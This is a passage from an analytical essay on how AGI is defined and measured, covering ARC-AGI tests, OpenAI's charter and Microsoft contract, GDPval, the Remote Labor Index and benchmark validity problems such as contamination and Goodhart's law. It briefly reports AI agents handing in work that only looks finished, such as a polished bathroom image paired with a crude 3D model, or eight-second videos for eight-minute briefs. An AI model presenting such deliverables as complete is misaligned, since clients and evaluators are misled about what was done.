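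Chollet's formula also leaves out computing costs, though he noted that other researchers might want to include them. Astra's best run cost about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid its human testers no more than about $21 per game. If "as efficiently as a human" included money, Astra would fall far short of that standard at present prices.

Chollet also admitted that nobody had established his first test's validity, or whether a good score predicts success at anything else. He hoped that a system able to solve it could learn a wide range of useful tasks from a few demonstrations, but warned that this might prove as wrong as earlier hopes that progress in chess would lead to progress in thinking generally. The natural check is to give systems with different ARC scores a set of unfamiliar real jobs and see whether the high scorers learn them faster. Even then, a puzzle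 score wouldn't show whether the system had found the rule the puzzle's designer intended.

### When the gaps run out

ARC Prize counts a system as AGI if it can learn "any skill a human can" with no more resources than a person needs. Because the definition is based on learning, a machine that can't yet speak Finnish could still qualify. But "any skill" covers much more than grid games, including riding a bicycle and comforting a child, and no finite set of games can show that a machine could learn all of these skills.

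The foundation therefore tries to find something that people learn easily and machines don't, builds a test around it, and starts again when machines catch up. When o3 did so well on ARC-AGI-1, Chollet wrote that AGI would have arrived once it became impossible to create tasks that were easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. TBPN Digest (2026) gives the same rule in its account of the ARC-AGI-3 launch, and reports that the foundation had already begun work on a fourth version and planned a fifth. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe the fourth version as a test of open-ended innovation.

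There is a good case that this is a principled way to move a test, as long as no one claims that passing the first version settles whether a system is AGI. If AGI means having no important gap compared with people, then a task that people find easy and every machine fails is a real counterexample to the claim that AGI has been reached, whatever those machines have done before. Each version has fixed rules, and a system can beat it, as Astra has now shown. *ARC-AGI-3* also acknowledges that the gap will keep changing and that new versions will be necessary.

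A fixed benchmark has the opposite weakness, since developers can train for it once they know what it contains. Replacing the test when this happens keeps the benchmark closer to what Chollet wanted to measure, and means a company can't reach AGI just by training for one published target.

The objection to this test is that nobody could ever know it had been passed. Even if a gap existed, the designers might fail to find it because they had run out of ideas. The foundation considered 414 candidate games to produce the 135 in ARC-AGI-3. If none of its next 400 candidates were hard for machines, someone else might still design a game that was.

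Some gap may also remain for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. Certain things will always be easy for people because they have human eyes, human bodies and a human childhood. The same rule could be applied in reverse, since designers could go on forever inventing tasks that are easy for machines and hard for people, such as multiplying two forty-digit numbers in one's head. We wouldn't conclude from this that people lack general intelligence.

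Chollet's partial answer is that intelligence is always relative to some range of tasks, and that he deliberately chose a human range. Limiting the tests to Core Knowledge also excludes many human peculiarities. But this answer makes his standard matching humans at what humans find easy. A machine could fall short of that standard in some small way and still learn nearly everything faster than we do, and it would be strange to say that such a machine wasn't generally intelligent.

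Nobody has said how long the search for a gap must fail before it counts as finished, and the rule would be more useful if it set a limit. For example, the foundation could give twenty independent teams a year to invent games that at least eight people in ten can finish and the best available system can't. It could announce beforehand that it will declare the gap closed if all twenty fail. This would turn Chollet's idea into an operational definition, although the number of teams and the deadline would be arbitrary. A later team could still find a gap, and the foundation would then have to admit that it had declared it closed too early.

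## Definitions by paid work and profit

OpenAI's best-known definition of AGI, from its 2018 charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Like Nilsson's employment test, it depends on performance at paid work, regardless of how the machine does it. OpenAI has also used a vaguer definition that doesn't mention work. *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans".

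### What the charter leaves open

"Most economically valuable work" could mean most jobs, most working hours or most wages. A town might have 40 office workers who earn $100,000 a year each, and 60 builders, cleaners and carers who earn $40,000 each. A system that outperformed all the office workers and nobody else would be AGI if the definition measures work by wages, because it would cover 62.5 per cent of them, but not if it counts jobs, because it would cover only 40 per cent.

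The value of work also changes once a machine can do it. If the system in this town does all the office work for a tenth of the old price, that work is worth $400,000 a year, while the other 60 people still earn $2.4 million. The system then outperforms people at only 14 per cent of the town's work by value, although it is as capable as before. Anyone using the definition must therefore choose which year's prices to apply, and those from before the system arrived seem the most sensible.

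The charter doesn't mention cost either, though cost could determine whether robots meet its definition for physical work. According to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), robots can perform three-quarters of physical job tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but they are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3 per cent of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 per cent.

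The charter sets no threshold for "highly autonomous," so it's unclear whether a system qualifies if it drafts a contract in a minute but a lawyer must spend an hour checking it.

### GDPval

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval could make part of this definition testable, although the company presents it as a way to anticipate AI's economic effects. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of American GDP, and picked the mainly computer-based occupations with the highest total earnings in each. These 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average, and their products include reports, spreadsheets and slide decks.

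For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. Each comparison took over an hour, and two experts agreed 71 per cent of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the professional in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. OpenAI's own GPT-5 won 39 per cent.

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much money a model would save if an expert checked its work and redid the task whenever the result wasn't good enough. The expected cost of a task is

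$$C = M + R + (1 - w)H$$

where $M$ is the cost of running the model, $R$ is the cost of the expert's review, $w$ is the model's win rate and $H$ is the cost of having the expert do the task from scratch. On average $H$ was $361 and $R$ was $86, while GPT-5 cost less than a dollar to run. With a win rate of 39 per cent, the expected cost is about $307, a saving of 15 per cent. If nobody checked the work, GPT-5 would look 474 times cheaper than the expert. With these figures, a model has to win about 24 per cent of the time before using it saves any money, and the older GPT-4o, at 12.5 per cent, would have made the work more expensive.

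The estimate leaves out the cost of serious mistakes. Experts classed roughly 3 per cent of GPT-5's losing entries as catastrophic, a category that included giving wrong diagnoses and recommending fraud.

Scores rose quickly after that. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.4 in March 2026, it reported that the model had matched or beaten professionals in 83 per cent of comparisons. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* uses the same tasks but compares models with one another, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. It therefore can't show whether a model outperforms a human. Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Opus 4.8 first in June 2026. In September, it placed GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means judges would prefer Sol's work about 56 per cent of the time. Astra took about half as many steps per task as Sol, so it may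 have done less work on each one.

### The Remote Labor Index

For the tasks in *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought finished projects from freelancers, mostly on the platform Upwork, along with the client's brief and any files the freelancer had worked from. The 240 projects include architecture, product design, video, audio and data analysis. Half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the average was 29 hours.

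Three people compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The share of projects that pass is the *automation rate*. In the first round, the agent Manus scored highest at 2.5 per cent, and GPT-5 scored 1.7 per cent. Some agents submitted eight-second videos when the brief asked for eight minutes, and others delivered corrupted files. The projects that Manus completed were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2 per cent, which is about half its automation rate.

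The judges agreed with one another 94 per cent of the time, but agreement is easy when nearly every project fails. Two judges who each accepted 3 per cent of the projects at random would also agree about 94 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also audited all the work that the judges had passed, which is a better safeguard.

By summer 2026 the best score was 15.8 per cent, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 per cent. Some of the improvement probably came from the new test conditions, which gave agents up to 24 hours per project, more than thirty professional applications, and a second agent that criticised their work until it found no more faults or the budget ran out. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) reports that in November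 2026 Anthropic published a score of 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2, compared with about 21 per cent each for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Human judges are still necessary. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it to match the human pass rate on older models. The judge then passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as human judges did. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was a crude, untextured shape. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software, which AI judges are still bad at.

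### Why the two benchmarks disagreed

In autumn 2025, people could cite one careful benchmark to claim that AI was close to matching professionals and another to claim that it could do almost none of their work. GPT-5 won 39 per cent of its comparisons on the first and passed 1.7 per cent of the projects on the second.

Stricter judging doesn't seem to be the main reason. Both benchmarks compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and GDPval's grading could be harsh too. When experts looked again at the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work acceptable but the human's better.

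Project length does not seem to explain the difference between results on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. The Index's freelance projects took people about four times as long on average, and models did worse on GDPval's longer tasks. But the Center for AI Safety found that success on the Index did not fall as projects got longer. Models took minutes to finish some coding and digital art projects that would have taken a person hours, but failed at quick jobs such as transcribing music.

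The kind of work probably matters most. GDPval has a lot of writing and analysis, and GPT-5 lost there mainly because of formatting errors. An accountant may accept an ugly spreadsheet if the numbers are right. But many of the freelance projects consist of making something look or sound right, and an architect can't use a floor plan that doesn't match the client's sketch.

Neither collection is a fair sample of economically valuable work. GDPval is closer because it chose occupations by their total wages, but it left out work that people can't do on a computer, such as nurses' hands-on care. The Remote Labor Index reflects what people hire freelancers for, such as animation and sound editing, which account for a small share of any country's wages.

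GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both test work that someone has already defined. GDPval's tasks come with full instructions, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the prompts to less than half their length and left it to find the context. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that need a conversation with the client or a team. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, conclude that high scores on such benchmarks would not imply that AI could do all the work of digital professions. A model might write better legal memos than most lawyers but still be unable to find out what a client wants.

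Their employer, the research organisation Epoch AI, has since tried models on its own staff's regular tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects, where the models have to gather the context themselves. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent on the scoring guide, a big improvement on a smaller attempt in February, when AI failed every task. This doesn't mean that the models could replace 65 per cent of the staff, because a report that meets two-thirds of the requirements may still need a person to finish it.

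### A hundred billion dollars

A great deal of money depended on the definition of AGI in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest early investor. In public descriptions of its structure, OpenAI used to say that its board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and that Microsoft's licence covered only technology from before that point. OpenAI could therefore have cut Microsoft off from its best systems by declaring that they were AGI.

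In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had privately agreed on a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit, the most its earliest investors were entitled to receive. If the report is right, the figure was based on investors' returns rather than on how capable a machine must be.

Profit is a poor measure of general intelligence. Saudi Aramco made more than $100 billion in 2022 by selling oil. A company with no competitors could earn that much from a mediocre chatbot, while three companies with equally brilliant systems might undercut one another until none made a profit. The $100 billion figure makes some sense as a contract term, though, because it protected Microsoft from an early declaration of AGI and because methods for measuring profit are better established than methods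 for measuring intelligence. Aguilera Briones leaves contractual triggers out when he scores definitions of AGI, because they stipulate who has which rights and don't try to measure anything.

OpenAI and Microsoft announced changes to their agreement in October 2025. Under the new terms, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until that verification or until 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would last until 2032, even if some of them were AGI. In the announcement, the companies didn't say what definition the panel would use.

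In April 2026 they announced another amendment. OpenAI's payments would now continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, whatever its technology achieved, so the payments no longer depended on a decision about what AGI is.

### A system that may not work

The charter definition has advantages over the Microsoft version and over many of the tests described so far. Machines that outperform people at most paid work could change wages, taxes and the balance of power between countries, whether or not they understand anything. A government can prepare for those changes without first settling what the machines understand. The definition is also hard to game, because a system trained for one narrow test would not outperform people at thousands of different jobs.

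Who does the work depends on more than ability. Suppose a company builds a system that could do nine jobs in ten better and more cheaply than people, but every government bans it from paid work. If AGI means a system that is actually doing most of the work, this system isn't AGI. If the governments later lift the ban and it takes over those jobs, it becomes AGI with no change to its software.

That can't be right as an account of what the machine is. A defender of the charter can reply, as Block did about the paralysed person, that what counts is what the system could do if nobody stopped it. Patwardhan and colleagues make the same choice for a practical reason. New technologies often take years or decades to spread through an economy, so employment and adoption figures lag far behind what a system can do.

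Counting capacities deals with the ban, but other obstacles are harder to classify. Suppose patients recover more slowly with a machine therapist because they don't trust machines. Their distrust could count as a prejudice that holds the machine back, like the ban, or as a failure at the job, since part of a therapist's job is to win the patient's trust. Price is also hard to classify. A robot that cleans a hotel room perfectly for $900 has the skill, but no hotel would say it outperforms a human cleaner.

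Employment figures can also overstate a machine's ability. Automated phone menus took over much of receptionists' work, though hardly anyone who has struggled to reach a person through one thinks it did the work better. Companies could replace receptionists with them because the menus were cheap and callers had no choice.

If we set aside law, demand and price, a definition by paid work is an ordinary behavioural definition. In Dhar and colleagues' formula, it takes the mix of tasks $Q$ from the labour market and weights each task by how much people pay for it. This is a good choice for studying wages but a strange one for studying intelligence, because it gives no weight to raising one's own children and a great deal to whatever pays well this year.

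## Why passing a test may not show the ability

An employer who replaces an accountant because a model did well on GDPval is trusting the model with work that nobody has tested. The reasoning behind that decision, and behind most claims that a test has revealed an ability, is short:

1. Among people, those who score high on test T nearly always have ability A.
2. This system scores high on T.
3. So this system has A.

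The conclusion doesn't follow, because the first premise is only about people. As in Chollet's example of chess, a test can show an ability in people because of how they get their scores. A woman who can define "lugubrious" and "perfunctory" has probably read a lot of books, and so can probably follow a long argument. A dictionary also defines both words correctly, but it can't follow an argument.

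The argument therefore needs a further premise, that the system got its score by a method that would also succeed at the other tasks A involves. The method needn't resemble the human one. People who hold a purely behavioural definition need this premise too, because an ability covers many more tasks than any test of it.

According to *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), Mancoridis and colleagues similarly argued in 2025 that a good benchmark score shows understanding of a concept only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. A teacher can use ten questions to check whether a pupil understands fractions because she knows how children usually get fractions wrong and chooses questions that expose those errors. A model that misunderstands fractions in a quite different way might get all ten right.

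Models make mistakes that people with similar achievements wouldn't. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, mentions systems that can solve research-level mathematics problems and yet claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. There is also direct evidence that a test that works on people can mislead about models. Reynolds describes a study by Jung and colleagues, who gave language models psychological questionnaires written for people. The scores were related to one another roughly as psychologists would expect, so that models that gave more sexist answers also tended to give more racist ones. But the questionnaires ranked the models differently than matching behavioural tasks did, and models that scored as more sexist or racist on the questionnaires tended to behave less so in the tasks. The study measured attitudes rather than abilities, but tests of either infer a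 trait from a score.

### How a high score can mislead

Most simply, a test may cover too little of the ability. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports an analysis of 20 question-answering benchmarks, several of which had disproportionately many questions about men and about Western places. A model could score well on those and still answer questions about Lagos poorly. Benchmarks can also miss some capabilities entirely. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a comparison of 194,955 benchmark questions with the capabilities that matter under the European Union's AI Act. About 62 per cent of the relevant coverage concerned a model's tendency to make things up, and no questions covered self-replication or evading human oversight.

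A score can also reflect something other than the ability. Caban describes a check of ten benchmarks for AI agents, which found flawed tasks in seven. On one set of airline-booking tasks, an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent. Presumably some customers asked for changes that the airline's rules forbid, so the right result was to leave their bookings unchanged. Another agent that scored 45 per cent might seem to handle nearly half the tasks competently, though it would be only seven points ahead of the agent that did nothing.

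*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified, for years a leading test of programming ability, has 500 problems from open-source software projects. The model changes the code, and automatic tests check whether the change works. The original programmers' fixes are public, so they may be in the training data of a model trained on public code. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit which found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the company said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability.

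The audit also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. An excellent programmer who fixed every bug could therefore lose marks on up to 82 of the 500 problems because her fix differed from the one the tests expected. This makes the first fault worse, because a model that remembers the original fix can pass these tests. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore be better evidence of memory than of programming skill. The 59.4 per cent figure doesn't apply to the other 362 problems, since OpenAI picked the ones that models often got wrong.

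Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, recounts how Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems published before 5 September 2021 but none of those published later. The later problems had the same difficulty rating, so GPT-4 had most likely memorised the earlier ones. Outsiders often can't check for this because they don't know what data a model was trained on. In October 2024, a survey of 30 prominent language models found that the developers of only nine had reported how far training and test data overlapped.

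A test can stop measuring an ability well even if none of its questions leak. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds roughly that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Developers want high benchmark scores because customers and investors look at them, so they train on tasks that resemble the benchmark, and their scores rise faster than their models' ability. Branford and Kraft cite Yann LeCun's admission, after he left Meta, that the results for its Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks. They also object that OpenAI paid to create FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and gave only a verbal promise not to train on it. The arrangement gave outsiders reason to be suspicious, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI broke its promise.

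Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, found what may be an effect of training for a particular test. Testers usually give ARC puzzles to a language model as text, with the digits 0 to 9 standing for colours. The researchers replaced the digits with symbols such as "!" and "&" and changed nothing else. In two runs on ARC-AGI-1, GPT-5.2 scored 77 and 81 per cent with digits but 63 and 67 per cent with symbols. On ARC-AGI-2 it fell from about 23 per cent to 17 and 13. Part of the usual score therefore depends on the digits, although they are an arbitrary choice. The researchers suggest that training on ARC tasks had made the model too used to the standard format. They call the experiment preliminary, and some of the drop might come from the symbols being harder to read as a grid.

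### A review of 445 benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) studied how common the weaknesses behind these faults are. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for new language-model benchmarks and selected 445. Then 29 experts answered a fixed list of questions about each benchmark.

| What the experts looked for | Share |
|---|---|
| The paper defines what the benchmark measures | 78% of benchmarks |
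| The definition is contested | 48% of those with a definition |
| The tasks include complete real-world tasks | Under 10% of benchmarks |
| The sampling of questions is at least partly random | 17% |
| The paper uses statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results | 16% |
| The paper compares scores with a human baseline | 32% |
| The paper gives evidence of construct validity | 53% |

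At least 27 per cent of the benchmarks relied partly on questions chosen because they were easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger with a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Exam setters choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well it handles awkward ones.

The review has limits. Pairs of experts assessed 46 of the papers, and their agreement was only moderate. The papers also date from 2024 or earlier, before GDPval or ARC-AGI-3. And a benchmark can be valid even if its authors never argue that it is, so the 47 per cent without such evidence aren't necessarily bad tests, though readers have less reason to trust them.

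Only 31 per cent of the papers compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting. In one such comparison, Dhar and colleagues set models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 beside their ratings on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. They found that a model with a higher ARC score didn't necessarily have a higher rating. Votes are a doubtful measure of ability, since people may prefer a confident or flattering answer, but the result shows that doing well at the puzzles doesn't guarantee that a model is more useful to the public.

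In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Deborah Raji and colleagues objected to the idea of a benchmark for a general ability. The title comes from a *Sesame Street* children's book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. They argued that, just as no museum could contain everything, no set of tasks can represent "visual understanding" or "language understanding", because every dataset is finite and comes from a particular context. Their examples include ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks, which researchers had come to treat as measures of progress towards general abilities.

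Taken literally, this argument would also rule out learning anything about millions of voters from a poll of a thousand. Polls work because the population of voters is known and pollsters can sample it more or less at random. Raji and colleagues are right that a benchmark's designers can't randomly sample all the tasks that require visual understanding, because nobody has a list of them, and adding another ten thousand photographs wouldn't make the sample random.

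### Right answers by an unintended rule

When a test records only answers, it is hard to check whether the system used the ability being tested to reach them. Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute has asked models for their reasons as well as their answers. Its main study used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles in the style of ARC that each focus on a simple concept such as "inside and outside". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reported that people had solved 91 per cent of these puzzles and GPT-4 had solved 25 per cent.

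Beger and colleagues gave the puzzles to three newer models: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each model had to produce the answer and state the rule it had used. The researchers then sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples without capturing it, and those that didn't fit the examples.

In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects from a grid. Claude stated that rule, but Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the digit that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. Gemini's rule happened to fit all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude gave the right answer by finding the colours that appeared least often and choosing the one with the second-smallest digit.

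| Solver | Correct answers | Correct answers with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | about 19% |
| People | 73% | about 7% |

These are the models' results on text versions of the puzzles, with a moderate amount of reasoning and access to programming tools. The human score is lower than in 2023 probably because the new study counts only first attempts.

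On accuracy alone, o3 looks slightly better than people at abstract reasoning, but more than a quarter of its correct answers came with a rule that might fail if the colours were renumbered or the objects moved. The comparison with people is less certain than it looks in the table, partly because about 19 per cent of the rules people gave for correct answers were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those answers relied on shortcuts, the human share would be about 26 per cent, almost the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, but the true gap could be well below 20 points. People also saw coloured pictures, so digits could not mislead them.

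A model may not have used the rule it states to produce its answer. The researchers found that the rule matched the accompanying answer in over 90 per cent of the cases they examined. The rules are therefore reasonable evidence of how the models solved the puzzles, though a model could still have found the answer first and the rule afterwards.

When the models saw pictures, their scores understated their ability rather than overstating it. With tools, o3 solved only 29 per cent of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40 per cent. Gemini solved 6 per cent and stated the intended rule for 24 per cent. The models often found the intended rule but failed to draw the grid correctly, partly because they misjudged its size.

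*PotARCin*, a later study from September 2026, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 400 of the original ARC puzzles. For each puzzle's rule, a model had to write a program that applies it, pick out the examples that follow it, invent a new example, repair a broken one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. The models succeeded at all five tasks on 21 to 58 per cent of the puzzles, 25 to 52 percentage points below their ordinary scores. On 50 new puzzles, the range was 1 to 8 per cent.

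Some of that drop is arithmetic, since a model with a 90 per cent chance at each of five independent tasks would complete all five only 59 per cent of the time. There was no formal human study for comparison, and anyone who can't program would fail the first task on every puzzle. After writing a correct program for a rule, models often contradicted that rule in the other tasks, which is better evidence of a problem than the drop itself. A person who understood the rule well enough to program it would rarely do that.

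Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built a generator of new puzzles for ConceptARC's 16 concepts, described in *ConceptARC at Scale*, and gave each puzzle ten test grids. Their best model, the openly available Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one of the ten in 93 per cent of the puzzles but all ten in only 23 per cent. The model probably found a usable rule for many puzzles, and something less reliable for the rest. It got 63 per cent of the individual grids right, and if it had had an independent 63 per cent chance on each grid, it would have completed only about 1 per cent of the puzzles. The 23 per cent figure may also understate how often it found the rule, because even a solver that always knew the rule would complete only 60 per cent of the puzzles if it made a mistake on one grid in twenty.

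Mondorf and colleagues also found that puzzles requiring the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, produced similar patterns inside the model even when they looked different. They compared a reference puzzle with two others, one that shared an operation with it and one that didn't. The pattern for the puzzle that shared an operation was closer to the reference 73 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. Controlling for a range of visual similarities barely reduced this. The argument from scores needs this kind of evidence, because it bears on how the model gets its answers. The researchers caution that they haven't shown that the model relies on these patterns when it solves a puzzle.

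### Sound results that don't add up

Suppose that researchers fixed all these faults and each conclusion from each benchmark was sound. Reynolds argues that the conclusions still might not combine into the larger one that people want. He writes this as

$$\text{Warr}(C_1) \wedge \text{Warr}(C_2) \not\Rightarrow \text{Warr}(C_2 \circ C_1)$$

Here $C_1$ and $C_2$ are two steps in an argument, $\text{Warr}$ means that there is enough evidence for a step, and $C_2 \circ C_1$ is the argument that takes $C_1$ and then $C_2$. Having enough evidence for each step separately doesn't guarantee enough evidence for the combined argument.

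One reason is that tests of separate steps may leave part of the task untested. Reynolds imagines a model that answers 90 per cent of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts, and lawyers who catch 99 per cent of the invented citations in drafts from a legal research tool. These results would not show that the final memos are reliable, because the first study did not test searching and the second counted only invented citations. If the tool overlooked an important case in a fifth of its searches, a fifth of the memos could be wrong even though both results were true. In a similar real case, companies advertised legal research tools as free of invented material because the tools drew on trusted databases, but a later evaluation of two such products found invented material in more than 17 per cent of answers.

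The steps can also meet and still fail. Suppose two systems each write 100 legal memos and the same lawyers review them. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Defective drafts | Defects the lawyers catch | Defective final memos |
|---|---|---|---|
| System with a low benchmark score | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| System with a high benchmark score | 10 | 7 | 3 |

One study correctly finds that the high scorer writes fewer defective drafts, and another correctly finds that lawyers catch 90 per cent of defects (45 out of 50). Together, these results imply that one defective final memo will come from the high scorer and four from the low scorer. In fact, more come from the high scorer, because its few mistakes are subtle omissions, while the low scorer's are mostly obvious inventions.

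A claim of general intelligence usually combines results from many tests. Separate studies might show that a model's mathematics score carries over to unseen textbook problems, its coding score to real bug fixes, and its law score to a certain kind of research request. But "general" also covers work that none of the studies sampled. The same scores would fit the narrower hypothesis that the model does well at short tasks with all the information supplied. Another short, self-contained test in a fourth subject wouldn't help to distinguish this from general intelligence. A longer task in one of the original three subjects would be more informative.

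Reynolds allows that there could be evidence of broad ability. A chain of studies can support a conclusion as broad as the chain itself, if each study's conclusion really is the next one's starting point and somebody has tested each connection. This is mostly ordinary caution about generalising, but it rules out a common way of arguing for AGI, by listing subjects in which a model scores well and treating the length of the list as proof that the model would do well in the others.

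### The case for relying on tests

Human exams have nearly all the same faults as benchmarks. Students memorise past papers, teachers teach to the test, and questions leak. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that lawyers don't spend all day answering bar exam questions, but we still require them to pass the exam. We also license doctors without proof that each one reasoned through their exams in the intended way. A defender of benchmarks can fairly object that critics hold machines to a standard that human exams don't meet.

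An imperfect test can be worth using, but exams are only part of how we judge people. New doctors work under supervision for years, and we know from long experience what people who pass medical exams can usually do. Machines can build up a similar record, but developers replace a model within months, and evidence about the old model may not apply to the new one.

Failing an easy test is informative even if passing it isn't. If a system can't count the chairs in a clear photograph, we can conclude without a theory of vision that its visual understanding isn't general. Critics rely on this reasoning when they cite failure on a simple puzzle as evidence against a model. But the test has to be fair, because a system can fail for reasons outside the model, as the harness's effect on ARC-AGI-3 scores shows.

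A third reply is that many varied, unseen tests can make the alternatives to real ability very improbable. Suppose a system with the ability passes each test 90 per cent of the time, and a system without it passes 50 per cent of the time by using tricks. After $n$ passes on independent tests,

$$\text{odds of ability} = \text{starting odds} \times \left(\frac{0.9}{0.5}\right)^n$$

Several passes together can be strong evidence of the ability even if no single test is conclusive. A sceptic who starts at odds of 10 to 1 against the ability should think it nearly twice as likely as not after five passes, and about 36 times as likely as not after ten.

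The calculation depends on the tests being independent. If one trick would pass all ten, then ten passes are no stronger evidence than one, and the sceptic should still think the ability unlikely, at odds of roughly 1 to 6. The variety of the tests therefore matters more than their number. Dhar and colleagues' guarantee for learning several tasks together improves by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ tasks, so a hundred tasks would make it ten times tighter. But it has a similar condition, that the new tasks come from the same pool as the old ones, and this is in doubt when somebody claims that a system can do anything.

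The history of the thermometer offers a defence against the objection that we can't test for general intelligence until we know what it is. *Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the philosopher Hasok Chang, describes how physicists faced the same problem with temperature. To check whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, they had to know the temperature, which required a reliable thermometer.

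Scientists got out of the circle gradually, at each stage using a standard they knew to be imperfect to build a better one. People first judged heat by touch, and they trusted early instruments because the readings mostly agreed with touch. They then used the instruments to find errors in touch, such as lukewarm water feeling hot to a cold hand and cold to a hot one. Later, thermometers containing different fluids gave different readings. In the 1840s the physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested which types gave consistent readings from one thermometer to another. Air thermometers did better than mercury ones, whose readings at high temperatures depended on the kind of glass. Physicists eventually developed a theory of temperature that they could use to correct the instruments.

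AI testing could develop as thermometry did, and to some extent it has. Chollet's group, for example, redesigned its puzzles to resist brute-force search. On this view, the contested definitions that Bean and colleagues counted, 48 per cent of the total, are normal for a young science. Critics who demand a finished theory of intelligence before anyone measures it are setting a condition that early thermometry did not meet.

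Progress in measuring AGI can be expected to be slower than it was in measuring temperature, for two reasons. First, different thermometers roughly agreed from the start, but a system can meet one measure of AGI and fail another. Second, physicists could take their time studying a faulty thermometer because nobody made money from a higher reading, whereas companies that compete on a flawed benchmark have an immediate incentive to train their systems to score well on it.

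### What more tests could settle

Better testing can correct most of the faults in individual benchmarks without solving any philosophical problem, though it costs money. Running an agent that does nothing shows how many marks can be gained without doing the task. Problems written after a model's training has ended can't be in its training data, and replacing digits with symbols shows whether the model depends on a particular format. Requiring a model to apply the same rule several times makes it harder to pass by using a shortcut. An independent organisation can keep questions secret and replace them regularly, which makes it harder for developers to tailor their models to the test.

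More tests can't settle the disagreement over which ability should be called "general intelligence". No number of right answers would satisfy Block or Searle either, because their requirements concern what happens inside the system. Experiments like those by Mondorf and colleagues may help check whether a system meets Block's requirements, but not Searle's.

No finite set of tests can show that a system can do every intellectual task, mainly because the claim is too broad. A law firm could check a narrower claim, such as a developer's statement that a model can handle the firm's termination-clause research for the next six months with a defect rate below 3 per cent after review.

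## Claims that AGI has arrived, and who decides

*Arrival claims* are public statements that an existing system is already AGI. They are rarely as specific as a promise about termination clauses, which a law firm can check because it includes the task, the period and the error rate. Some people define AGI before announcing its arrival, while others leave their audience to guess what they mean.

### From "sparks" to the "AGI era"

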